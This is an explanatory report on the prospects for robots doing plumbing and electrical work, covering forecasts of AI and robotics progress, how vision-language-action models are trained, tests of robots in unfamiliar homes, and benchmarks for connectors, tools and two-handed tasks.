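The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. It asked them what the world would look like in 2030.

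In the most advanced scenario, called "rapid", robots move around all homes with ease and do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Read literally, that includes plumbing repairs. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, where robots can get around homes and perform basic tasks. That sounds more like helping a plumber than doing the repair. The two add up to 61%. The combined figures for the other groups are similar, at 62% for AI experts, 59% for the public and 55% for superforecasters. The published summary doesn't split these figures between the two scenarios.

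The 14% applies to the whole rapid scenario, which also includes AI that outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would match the world most closely, not that every part of it would come true. A respondent might well choose the rapid scenario for a world where, by 2030, AI can run companies but robots still drop plates, so the economists' 14% includes some probability of such worlds. It could also leave out worlds where robots advance quickly but everything else progresses moderately. The first kind of world looks more likely at the moment, so the economists' probability for the rapid scenario's robots alone is probably below 14%.

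The institute's monthly survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), used similar scenarios, and its experts gave a higher figure of 23% for rapid progress by 2030. The institute reported the answers as probabilities, but *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the survey asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 25% for rapid progress.

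*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises a different objection, that even the survey's least advanced scenario, "slow progress", includes a statement about household robots that Metaculus forecasters might not expect to come true until 2032. Panelists who think home robots will still be failing in 2030 have no scenario that fits their view, so the survey can't measure how many of them there are.

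LEAP's forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are no substitute because they exclude physical work; the panel covers robotics in a separate wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039. That implies a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 for desk work alone, compared with Manifold's 65% for a complete robot plumber. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since a robot could do plumbing without matching top professionals at desk work, but probably few people would hold both.

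### Forecasts of employment

A forecast of employment in a trade should reflect wide use of robots, the last of the four events. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* is one of a set of forecasts of US employment by occupation, measured against 2025. In the same set, the median forecast for construction workers on 5 December 2026 was a 0.7% fall by 2035, and the middle half of the forecast ranged from a 16% fall to a 12% rise.

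If the forecast follows the official categories, it covers electricians and plumbers along with carpenters, roofers and many others. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 9% for electricians and 4% for plumbers. Both figures are within the middle half of the platform's forecast but above its median. The forecasters seem to allow for a bad outcome that the official projections don't show, but not to expect it.

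A housing slump could also cause a fall in employment, and a boom in data centres could keep employment up even with thousands of robots at work. Forecasters did discuss robots in their comments on labourers and movers. One thought some near-term impact was almost inevitable because humanoid companies are aiming at this kind of work. Another called humanoids experimental, slow and expensive, but saw almost unlimited potential once they mature. Yann Riviere pointed out that eliminating seven million jobs would require building a great many robots.

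The economists reasoned similarly. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected the share of American adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030, and they attributed about half of the long-run decline to AI. Some explained their growth forecasts by noting that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity, and that robot factories take years to build.

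| Question | Who answered, and when | Answer | Closest event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring a new house | About 250 AI researchers, Oct 2023 | 50% by 2040 | Before a demonstration, since a lab need only be able to build it |
| Fully replacing a plumber | Manifold, Feb 2026 | 65% before 2040 | Reliable work in unseen buildings, at any cost |
| Reliable household robot | Manifold, Dec 2025 | 49% before 2030 | Reliable work, but on chores |
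| Robot that learns from video for under $20,000 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% before 2030 | Price of the machine, not of the work |
| Robots that do nearly all household tasks faster than people, with other advances | 69 economists, 2025–26 | 14% in 2030 | Reliable work in unseen buildings |
| Number of US construction workers | Platform forecasters, Dec 2026 | −0.7% by 2035 | Wide use, mixed with other causes |

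### How accurate pooled forecasts have been

One forecast in the 2023 survey has already proved badly wrong. The survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the pooled answer was a 50% chance within 27 years, or by 2050. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of those problems, in November 2026, about three years after the survey and almost 24 years before the forecast date. The question specified a solution without further human input, so the proof may not strictly qualify if the AI had help, but the forecast was still far too late.

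One early success doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable, since a 50% chance by 2050 allows some chance by 2026. But more recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although on a version of the test that changes over time.

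Pooled forecasts do better over a single year. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a crowd's predictions for 2025 were about right on AI test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily have been chance. A good record over one year is therefore little help in choosing between a forecast of robot plumbers in 2032 and one of 2060.

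The record on physical work is shorter and suggests the opposite. Between 2016 and the surveys of 2022 and 2023, researchers pushed back their dates for the full automation of truck driving, surgery and retail sales, but brought forward the date for AI research. This suggests that later respondents thought the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic about physical and face-to-face jobs.

It is too early to judge the forecasts for household tasks. The 2023 survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as an average clothing-store employee by 2033 at the latest. It didn't ask about assembling furniture, and its closest question was about LEGO. An expert panel surveyed in 2020 and 2021 thought that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years, which means by 2030 or 2031. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) says Figure reported that its robot finished 56%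 of whole tasks in 30 homes that were new to it. That was the company's own test, and the paper says home robots still depend on remote operators for much of what they can't do. The result is real progress, but a 56% completion rate would be too low for a tradesperson.

The wiring forecast can't have been too long by as large a factor as the mathematics forecast. The mathematics milestone took three years instead of the predicted 27, a factor of about nine. Dividing the 17-year wiring forecast by nine gives a little under two years, which would mean that a laboratory could have built a robot to wire a whole house by autumn 2025. There is no sign that any could, and a year after that date Musk was still listing hands, reliability and the AI itself among Optimus's unsolved problems.

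The surveyed researchers expected a robot to wire a new house ten years before AI solved a great open problem, and five years before AI could routinely prove theorems fit for top journals. But AI solved a great open problem before a robot wired a new house. The researchers had misjudged how hard abstract reasoning was for machines compared with physical work, so a plumber or electrician might reasonably conclude that the trades are safer than the survey suggested.

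Wiring a house also takes reasoning, because the robot has to read drawings, follow the electrical code, plan a route for each cable and notice when a joist isn't where the drawing puts it. If the researchers' 17 years included a long wait for AI to develop those abilities, 2040 is too late, because AI now largely has them. If they were mainly waiting for hands that can push stiff cable into a crowded box, AI's progress in mathematics is little reason to change the date. The researchers weren't asked for their reasons, so their answers don't show which they had in mind. Better AI could also help engineers design the hands, which many respondents may not have taken into account in 2023.

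On balance, the evidence justifies moving the forecast date for a robot wiring a house somewhat earlier than 2040 and being less sure of it. It justifies a smaller change for repairs in old houses, which the question didn't cover, and a smaller one still for wide use. Everyone can have an AI's proof of a theorem the same day, but if a laboratory's robot wired its first house in 2033, seven years ahead of the forecast, more robots would still have to be manufactured before they could be widely used.

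## Experiments on whether robots can work in places they have not seen

A robot that does plumbing or other service work would have to work in buildings that nobody had prepared for it. Since 2025, laboratories have tested this ability by taking robots into homes that were absent from the training data and measuring how much they got done on chores such as putting dishes in a sink or making a bed. None of the experiments involved a plumbing or electrical repair, but they are the most direct measurements so far of whether robots can work in unfamiliar places.

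### How a VLA learns and moves

Most of the robots in these tests run on a VLA, and most VLAs are built by roughly the same method. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of it in detail. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds AI models for many kinds of robot.

Engineers begin with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data to connect images with words. For π0.7 they used Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Such a model can identify a tap in a photograph and explain what it is for, but it can't produce the motor commands needed to turn one.

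Those come from demonstrations. A person steers the robot's arms through a task while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. Training then adjusts the parameters, θ, to maximise the average of

log π_θ(a | o, C)

Here a is the next short sequence of commands, o is the recent images and joint positions, and C is the context, which includes the instruction. The model gives those commands the probability π_θ(a | o, C). It learns to imitate the person by getting better at predicting what they did next, and it can become good at this without learning why the person made a movement.

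A second, smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", produces the movements. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 commands, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a new sequence based on newer images, so it corrects its movements two or three times a second. Figure's *Helix* uses a slow network to interpret the scene and a fast one to adjust the robot's movements 200 times a second.

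For longer jobs, a high-level model in π0.7 breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Another network can generate pictures of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later if the step is going well. The robot then tries to match these pictures, which can show details that words leave out, such as how to grip the handle.

Developers often fine-tune a VLA by training it further on demonstrations of one task or from one robot. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts the task itself and training favours the behaviour that worked. Physical Intelligence did this in November 2025 to improve an earlier model's success rate and speed on real tasks.

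π0.7 then learned from recordings of such attempts, including failures. People scored the recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the mistakes, and the robot's instructions at work always request a 5 with no mistakes. In a test on folding laundry, adding poorer recordings could make a model without these labels worse, while a model with them kept improving. That is encouraging for the trades, because recordings of a plumber's ordinary working week would include plenty of dropped screws.

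### Why an unfamiliar room can cause failure

A robot that learns by imitation may learn the wrong cue. If every training kitchen has the sink under a window, it could learn to reach towards the light. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, tested for this by blurring parts of the camera image and measuring how much the model's predicted movements changed. They then calculated what share of the most influential regions was irrelevant background, such as wall colour or reflections. This share predicted how well a model would cope with changed conditions. In failed attempts at stacking cups, the model relied more on background, texture and shadows, and less on the cups and the robot's own arm, than in successful ones.

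In a related failure, robots repeat what they learned in training even when told to do something else. In Physical Intelligence's training data, rubbish always went into the bin and dirty dishes into a tub. When Ai and colleagues asked for the reverse, the company's earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better. π0.7 had also been trained to move food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way, and it needed the generated pictures to do the reverse. Old houses are full of similar reversals. A previous owner may have swapped the hot and cold pipes, for example, and a robot that relied on its training would turn off the wrong one.

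### Epoch AI's assessment of March 2026

Epoch AI examined 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. For each task, it looked for evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer, and judged the best-performing robot, whatever its shape. It excluded robots that followed a script or were controlled by a person. Much of the evidence came from companies' own demonstrations, so a missing result may only mean that nobody had published one.

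They placed each task at one of five stages. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At the "significant limits in lab" stage, robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At the "validated in lab" stage, they can do most of what the task requires fairly reliably in controlled surroundings. A pilot deployment is real use within a limited area or scope, and a production deployment has proven its economic value.

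None of the six household tasks had got beyond the laboratory.

| Task | Stage in March 2026 | Reliability | Speed | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans | Towels about 5 times slower than a person, jeans at least 10 times | 50 new items in a new home |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try | Slow, with some videos sped up tenfold | New homes and new objects |
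| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job | Loading a dishwasher, about 40% slower | Worktops in new homes, but not dishwashers |
| Taking out the rubbish | Significant limits in lab | No robot has closed the bag | About 10 times slower | Very little |
| Watering plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves | Up to 2 times slower | None |
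| Cooking simple meals | Early research | Single skills only, such as making a sandwich | Sandwich 2.5 times slower | None |

The best reliability figure, a 99.4% success rate, was for a much narrower job. A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. Napkins are all alike and the robot stayed at one table, so this was close to factory work. Physical Intelligence's figures for clothes are lower because clothes vary, and household plumbing varies too.

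Epoch AI concluded that the main bottleneck was transferring skills to new tasks and settings. Companies had usually trained a robot for one task in one setting and filmed it there, and Epoch AI advised assuming no transfer unless a test had shown it. Robots in commercial use fit this explanation. Warehouse robots pick thousands of kinds of object with over 99% reliability because the owner can design the building around them. Navigation is further ahead than handling objects because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass. Repair robots might therefore be able to reach a boiler some years before they can do useful work on it.

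The researchers considered speed less important, since a robot can fold towels slowly while its owner is out. Speed matters more in repairs. If a person takes 1 to 2 hours to fit a shut-off valve, a robot 3 to 10 times slower would take 3 to 20 hours, with the water off for most of that time.

### Physical Intelligence's tests in unseen homes

The rating for bedroom tidying is based mainly on an experiment from April 2025. For *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 hours of data from two-armed robots on wheels doing household tasks in about 100 homes. This was a small part of the training material, and in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other robots, laboratory tasks and captioned images from the web.

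The researchers tested the robots in three real homes that were not used in training. They told the robots to put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer or clothes in a laundry basket, and ran ten trials of each task. Each trial took about two to five minutes. The robots consistently succeeded, although the scoring gave partial credit, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%.

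A second experiment measured how much the number of training homes mattered. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data the same so that only its variety differed. They tested each version in mock kitchens and bedrooms that it had not seen, and scores generally rose with the number of locations. A version trained on data from the test rooms themselves did about as well as the version trained on 104 other locations, so the robot with the most varied training lost almost nothing on these chores by working in an unfamiliar room.

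When the researchers left out the data from other robots and the web, the model did significantly worse, even if it had trained in the test rooms. Experience of many robots, objects and tasks helped more than experience of the kitchen where it was tested. This is encouraging for repair robots, because a company cannot train them in every customer's house, but it can collect varied data.

The failures are more relevant to repair work. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. Valves and pipe fittings vary much more than handles do, and they are more often corroded in place.

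A year later, Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 more varied instructions in four unseen kitchens and two unseen bedrooms. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, for example to tidy objects or clean up a spill. It followed a high share of the instructions, far more than the two previous models did. The score counted single instructions, so it doesn't show how often the robot completed a whole sequence.

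The company also tested whether skills transfer between robots. It had collected its laundry data mostly on small, light arms, and had none from a pair of larger, heavier industrial arms. Its model, π0.7, still folded shirts with the heavy arms 80% of the time, changing its grip to suit them. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. If this holds for other work, a company could collect demonstrations on cheap arms and use the skills on the stronger arms that plumbing would need.

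π0.7 had more trouble with new tasks than with new rooms. It could do some short new tasks without practice, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer on request, because the job had too many stages, but it could follow a person who talked it through them with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained the planning part of the system on those spoken instructions, without anyone having to steer the robot's arms. After that, the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with the coach.

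A plumber could in principle coach a robot in the same way, perhaps by phone, but coaching only combines movements the robot can already make. The air-fryer task needed pulling, lifting and placing, which were all common in the training data, and similar appliances had appeared in videos of people. Telling a robot to "loosen the nut without bending the pipe" helps only if it has learned to feel when the pipe is starting to bend.

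Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on tasks the model has seen, but 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of a task with a robot. If each of the seven steps in the valve job were an unseen task, a robot would finish about 21% of jobs at 80% a step and under 3% at 60%, by the same rough calculation used for 95% a step. The researchers also found it hard to say which tasks were truly unseen, since a dataset of that size may contain similar ones. The real gap between familiar and unfamiliar work could therefore be wider than they report.

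### Pretrained models against single-task specialists

The Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm, ran the largest comparison between general robot models and models trained for a single task, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation, according to Epoch AI. A model trained on broad data and then fine-tuned matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. A repair firm may therefore not get better results by training a separate model for each job.

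Toyota's pretrained model still needed task-specific data, so the result doesn't show that a general robot can do without such data. π0.7 had no extra training for the individual tasks, yet it did about as well as separate specialist models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and it worked faster on the boxes and some of the laundry. However, all these tasks were in its training data.

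Pretraining can also reduce the amount of practice that a new robot needs. *Beyond Data Scaling* (August 2026) reports fine-tuning a new model to control a simulated humanoid it had never trained on. With 20% of the available demonstrations, the model succeeded only 49.5% of the time, but that was slightly more often than a rival Nvidia model that had used all of them (47.6%).

The variety of a robot's training data seems to matter as much as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of their robot data, the model π0.7 became substantially worse at short tasks it had not seen. Removing a random fifth did much less harm. Plumbers' jobs vary in a similar way, so a company that wants a repair robot may gain more from data on a hundred different jobs than from data on ten thousand repetitions of one.

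Developers still expect to adapt their models. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to other companies, which upload their own data and fine-tune a model for their own robots. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce, but not eliminate, the data and effort that new tasks and places require. A homeowner with a leak can't supply data from the house before the robot starts work, as a warehouse can.

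### Figure's test in 30 homes

In March 2026 Epoch AI noted that Figure had not shown that its robot's skills carried over to new kitchens, and that its tidying demonstration seemed to take place in a controlled room. Six months later Figure tested its humanoid in 30 unfamiliar homes, where it completed 56% of whole tasks. Salvador (2026) reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the tasks were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed.

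Figure rented the homes, all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and collected no data in them before the test, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese account of the test. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. A trial failed if a person had to step in even once for safety. Staff also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the data for those tasks.

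A robot can score much lower when only fully completed tasks count. One that puts away each toy with 96% reliability will clear a room of 14 toys only about 56% of the time (0.96¹⁴), but partial credit of the kind used for π0.5 would give it a score of 96%. Repairs should be judged by the stricter rule, because a partly installed valve leaks.

Figure also compared two models with the same design and the same data for the three tasks. It trained one from scratch on that data, and first pretrained the other on Index, the company's large collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. The model trained from scratch succeeded in 9% of trials and the pretrained one in 56%. Since only the pretraining differed, this is strong evidence that training on recordings of people helps a robot work in unfamiliar homes. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model,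 but Figure did not.

Others in the industry disputed how much the robot had generalised, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law* (2026). The homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had trained on all three tasks elsewhere. It showed that it could make a bed in an unfamiliar home after learning to make beds, but not that it could do a chore it had not trained on.

The robot was also slow at fine work. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了* (2026) observed that it took more than five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video. But when it failed to grasp the last toy in a living room, it tried again from another angle without help. This ability matters in an unfamiliar building, where a robot's first attempt will often be slightly wrong.

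These results make part of the March assessment out of date. A humanoid has now done long tasks in homes that were new to it, and π0.7 has learned to use a kitchen appliance without anyone demonstrating it on a robot. The latter is a small step towards the flexible cooking that Epoch AI found nobody had attempted. The robots are still mostly too unreliable. Figure's result is also some progress towards Brett Adcock's goal for 2026 of long jobs in an unseen home, but these tasks took minutes, not days.

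Other developers have tested different kinds of transfer. According to Epoch AI, Skild AI's model can adapt to a jammed motor or a missing limb, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 keeps working when something physically disturbs the robot. Both abilities would be useful on a building site, but neither shows whether a robot can work in a house it has not seen. A robot running a model called Gen1.5 had learned to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers gave it a banana instead of the brush, it laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with that, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026). This is closer to how a repairer improvises without the right tool at hand, but it is only one demonstration.

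### What standard tests add

Each company chose its own homes, tasks and scoring, so Figure's 56% and Physical Intelligence's 60–80% are not directly comparable. Figure tested familiar tasks in new homes and gave no partial credit. Physical Intelligence's range covers new tasks, and new combinations of tasks and robots. Shared benchmarks are meant to solve this problem, and most use simulation because simulated tests are easy to repeat.

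Results vary widely between benchmarks. The model from *Beyond Data Scaling* succeeded 92.5% of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, 82.6% on LIBERO-Plus and 54.8% on VLA-Arena. On RoboDojo, one of the newest benchmarks, it succeeded 7.6% of the time, which ranked sixth among 35 models. A company could truthfully advertise only the first figure, so a success rate in a press release means little unless readers also know what the tasks were and how closely they resembled the training data.

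Researchers are trying to measure different kinds of novelty separately instead of combining them in a single score. *MESA*, published in November 2026, is a framework for testing compositional generalisation (roughly, combining known skills in new ways), semantic generalisation (coping with unfamiliar objects or descriptions) and spatial generalisation (coping with new positions and layouts). A new kitchen is mostly a spatial and semantic test. A repair is also a compositional test, because the worker has to combine known skills in an order that depends on what turns out to be wrong.

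### From a new kitchen to an unfamiliar boiler

In the unseen-home experiments, robots trained in about 100 homes did simple chores almost as well in a new home as in a familiar one. This removes one objection to robot repairers, that they would fail outside the laboratory because every house is different. If robots were trained on valve replacements recorded in a few hundred kitchens, the unfamiliarity of a new kitchen might be a fairly small part of the difficulty of replacing a valve there.

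Clearing the cabinet under the sink, one step of the valve job, is much like the robots' task of tidying toys into a basket. The cabinet is darker and more cramped than a living room, but a robot could probably manage this step within a few years.

A robot can pick up a plate in a new kitchen as it picked up others, but boilers differ by maker and decade in how the cover comes off, where the valves are and what the display means. The air-fryer experiment suggests that a robot could work through some of these differences with a coach or a manual. The trouble with drawer handles suggests that it would sometimes get stuck removing the cover.

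Epoch AI pointed out that new locations may be easier for robots than objects in an unexpected state, such as a nearly full dishwasher or a plate with dried food on it, and found that nobody had tested these variations. Repair workers are called out because something is in an unexpected state. A nut may have seized, or someone may have wrapped a joint in tape, and the worker has to notice this before applying force.

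A robot can't see much of that state in an ordinary camera image, such as whether a terminal in a fuse box is live or which part inside a boiler has failed. π0.7's generated pictures help with folding a shirt because a folded shirt looks different from an unfolded one. They would help less with tightening a pipe nut, because a properly tightened nut looks almost the same as one that will drip. The robot would need to measure something, with a meter or through its fingers, and use the result to choose its next movement.

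A separate AI model could do much of the diagnosis. Developers already connect general language models to their robots to interpret requests and track progress, and these models now reason far better than they did when most of these experiments began. A model given the right readings might identify a faulty boiler part as well as an engineer would, but the robot would still have to take the readings and fit the part.

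Mistakes are also harder to recover from in plumbing and electrical work. Figure's robot could reach again after missing a toy, and its success rate depends partly on such retries. A robot that threads a brass nut crookedly may ruin it on the first attempt, and one that touches the wrong terminal may not be able to try again. Household success rates are therefore a poor guide to electrical work in particular, even if the robot makes the same number of errors.

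Installation in new buildings avoids several of these problems, so the home experiments are better evidence that a robot could fit the same valve in 200 new flats than that it could replace an old valve in a stranger's kitchen. Figure's method could test valve replacement with few changes. The robot would replace a different old valve in each of 30 occupied houses, with no partial credit, and someone would return the next morning to check for leaks.

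## Experiments on tools, touch and tight spaces

Repair work takes more force than tidying a living room, and a robot's cameras show less of what matters. Nuts stick, cables spring back and the worker's own hand hides parts from view. Engineers were testing robots on such work years before anyone trained a VLA, and the best-known test included a valve, a power tool and an electrical plug.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

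DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster to speed up work on robots for places too dangerous for people. In the June 2015 finals, 23 teams each had an hour to get a robot through eight tasks, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). The robots carried their own power supply and had only a poor communication link to their operators. Each team ran the course twice and kept its better result.

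The robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, move a plug from one socket to another, cross rubble and climb stairs. Only three teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report. DRC-HUBO, a humanoid from the Korean university KAIST, won the $2 million first prize with a time of 44 minutes and 28 seconds.

IEEE Spectrum timed each task in the winning run. The robot took about 3 minutes to give the valve one full turn. Cutting a circle in the wall took about 11 minutes, because the robot first had to find a grip on the drill that let it work the switch. It then held the drill against the wall with a steady 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, while it cut. The plug task was the slowest, at 13 and a half minutes. The robot held the plug by the cable, apparently so that its hand wouldn't block the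 operators' view, and missed the socket before getting the plug in.

Most of the humanoids in the challenge fell, and none of the two-legged ones got up again. DRC-HUBO avoided falling partly by kneeling and driving on wheels built into its knees. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own explanations and found that people had caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams made a major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay or a failed task.

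The robots also coped badly with differences smaller than those a repairer meets several times a day. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Other behaviours that had worked perfectly in a team's laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical course.

Operators usually showed the robot where the valve or drill was, and the robot then followed a plan written for that one task. Atkeson and colleagues wrote that the most autonomy anyone could have expected was for a robot to obey an instruction such as "Turn valve 204 counterclockwise 360deg". No robot reached that level. Models like π0.7 now follow plain instructions for household tasks, so robots have probably improved most since 2015 at following instructions. Researchers are still working on how robots turn the valve. *Robotic Valve Turning* (2026) describes a way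 to correct a gripper's misalignment with the valve's axis by measuring how the valve resists being turned.

### Plugs, connectors and cables

Laboratories have studied insertion more than most other contact tasks, and robots are now good at the easier versions. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a robot inserted four types of rigid connector, including HDMI and USB, with a 100% success rate, taking 27 seconds for each. In *GaP* (2026), a robot plugged in a USB-C cable in 121 of 130 attempts, taking about 30 seconds each time.

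The *GaP* robot plugs in a cable partly by measuring force, much as people feel for the port on the back of a television. It lines up with the port, touches it, and tries positions within a one-centimetre square. A position is promising if the plug advances more than 3 millimetres against less than 10 newtons of resistance. The robot counts the plug as fully in when it is more than 6 millimetres deep under 30 newtons. To remove the plug, the robot pulls while wiggling the cable twice a second.

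A high score can depend on where the task starts and stops. In the *Event2Reward* (2026) tests, the robot started with the electrical plug or computer memory module already in its gripper. The memory module counted as installed even if the clips that hold it in place hadn't closed. The Ethernet test was the only one in which the robot had to pick up the part, a connector with its cable attached, from the table.

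Flexible cable is harder because it moves when the robot does. In *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026), a machine assembled 67 of 80 ribbon cables correctly, or about 84%. When the researchers tested the stages separately, it aligned the cable in 43 of 50 trials and inserted it in 49 of 50, so most of the difficulty was in positioning the cable. The battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots in its factory connect flexible cables to battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. If CATL is right, robots can handle flexible cable reliably, at least where every battery pack is alike.

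Data centres are a more realistic setting for tradespeople. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board that imitates the crowded racks where technicians maintain cables. The robot had to unplug a fibre-optic connector, press its end against a cleaning pad and put it back. The best model completed both the grasp and the reinsertion in 76% of trials, after about 100 demonstrations of each phase. But the researchers left every other port empty because their two-finger gripper couldn't handle a connector cleanly among tightly packed connectors. In a real rack, the gaps between cables can be less than a millimetre.

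Epoch AI's hardest cabling task was to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer case and have the machine start up normally. No robot had attempted it by March 2026. The closest demonstration was by Gemini Robotics 1.5, which plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, where nothing is in the way. An electrician working in a crowded junction box also has little space and a poor view, and the wire is stiffer. The data-centre board has a companion designed for this sort of work, with connectors behind walls and lights that show whether each one has made contact, but so far results have been reported only for the data-centre board.

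For electrical panels, the closest work is on building new ones. *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) describes how a robot can clip terminals onto a DIN rail, the metal strip that holds components inside a cabinet. The terminal again starts in the gripper. The robot lowers it until it detects contact, slides it along with constant force until a hook catches the edge of the rail, and pivots it into place. This could help workshops that assemble panels, but an electrician working on an old panel first has to work out how someone else wired it.

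### Wrenches, hammers and furniture

Robots have made less progress with tools. Epoch AI placed furniture assembly at its earliest research stage. In the best demonstration it found, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person drove all the screws. The final plank had special handles for the robot to hold.

*ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. A hinge keeps a door on course even if the robot pushes a little wrongly. A screwdriver has no such guide, so the person or robot using it has to hold it in the screw while twisting it, and it can slip out or push in the wrong direction.

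The benchmark has 36 tasks, including tightening a nut with a wrench, driving a screw and installing a light bulb. Any laboratory can 3D-print the parts. Some contain springs, so researchers can make a door handle stiffer or a socket tighter without changing how it looks. This imitates one problem in repair work well, because two valves that look the same may need very different amounts of force. The benchmark doesn't yet cover flexible objects, and turning a printed nut on a clean thread is still very different from turning a brass one that has been under a dripping joint for thirty years.

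Two-handed work is difficult even in simulation, where nothing wears out. DexJoCo, a benchmark published in 2026, tests simulated hands on 11 tasks. *Beyond Actions* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares its new model with two others, with 150 runs of each model on every task.

| Simulated task | Best of the two older models | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Two-handed assembly | 1% | 9% |
| Average of five two-handed tasks | 15% | 37% |
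| Hammering a nail | 85% | 87% |
| Pinching with tongs | 43% | 5% |

The new model more than doubled the average score on two-handed tasks, which is fast progress for one paper, but it was much worse with the tongs than the earlier model. Since a model can improve on average and still get worse with a particular tool, a company would have to test each new version on the whole range of jobs before sending it into customers' houses.

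The hammering result may not hold for real hammers. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, humanoids struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails, although two robots ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026). Gizmodo reported that the practical events generally gave only half credit to a robot that finished by remote control. The comparison is loose because the Beijing robots were not running Lin and colleagues' model, but it does suggest that hammering real nails is harder than hammering simulated ones.

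### Holson's household Olympics

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), Benjie Holson challenged other roboticists to complete 15 tasks that he thought would require new techniques. He divided the tasks into five events: doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet work. Each event had a bronze, silver and gold task. Entrants had to film a robot working by itself, at normal speed and without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

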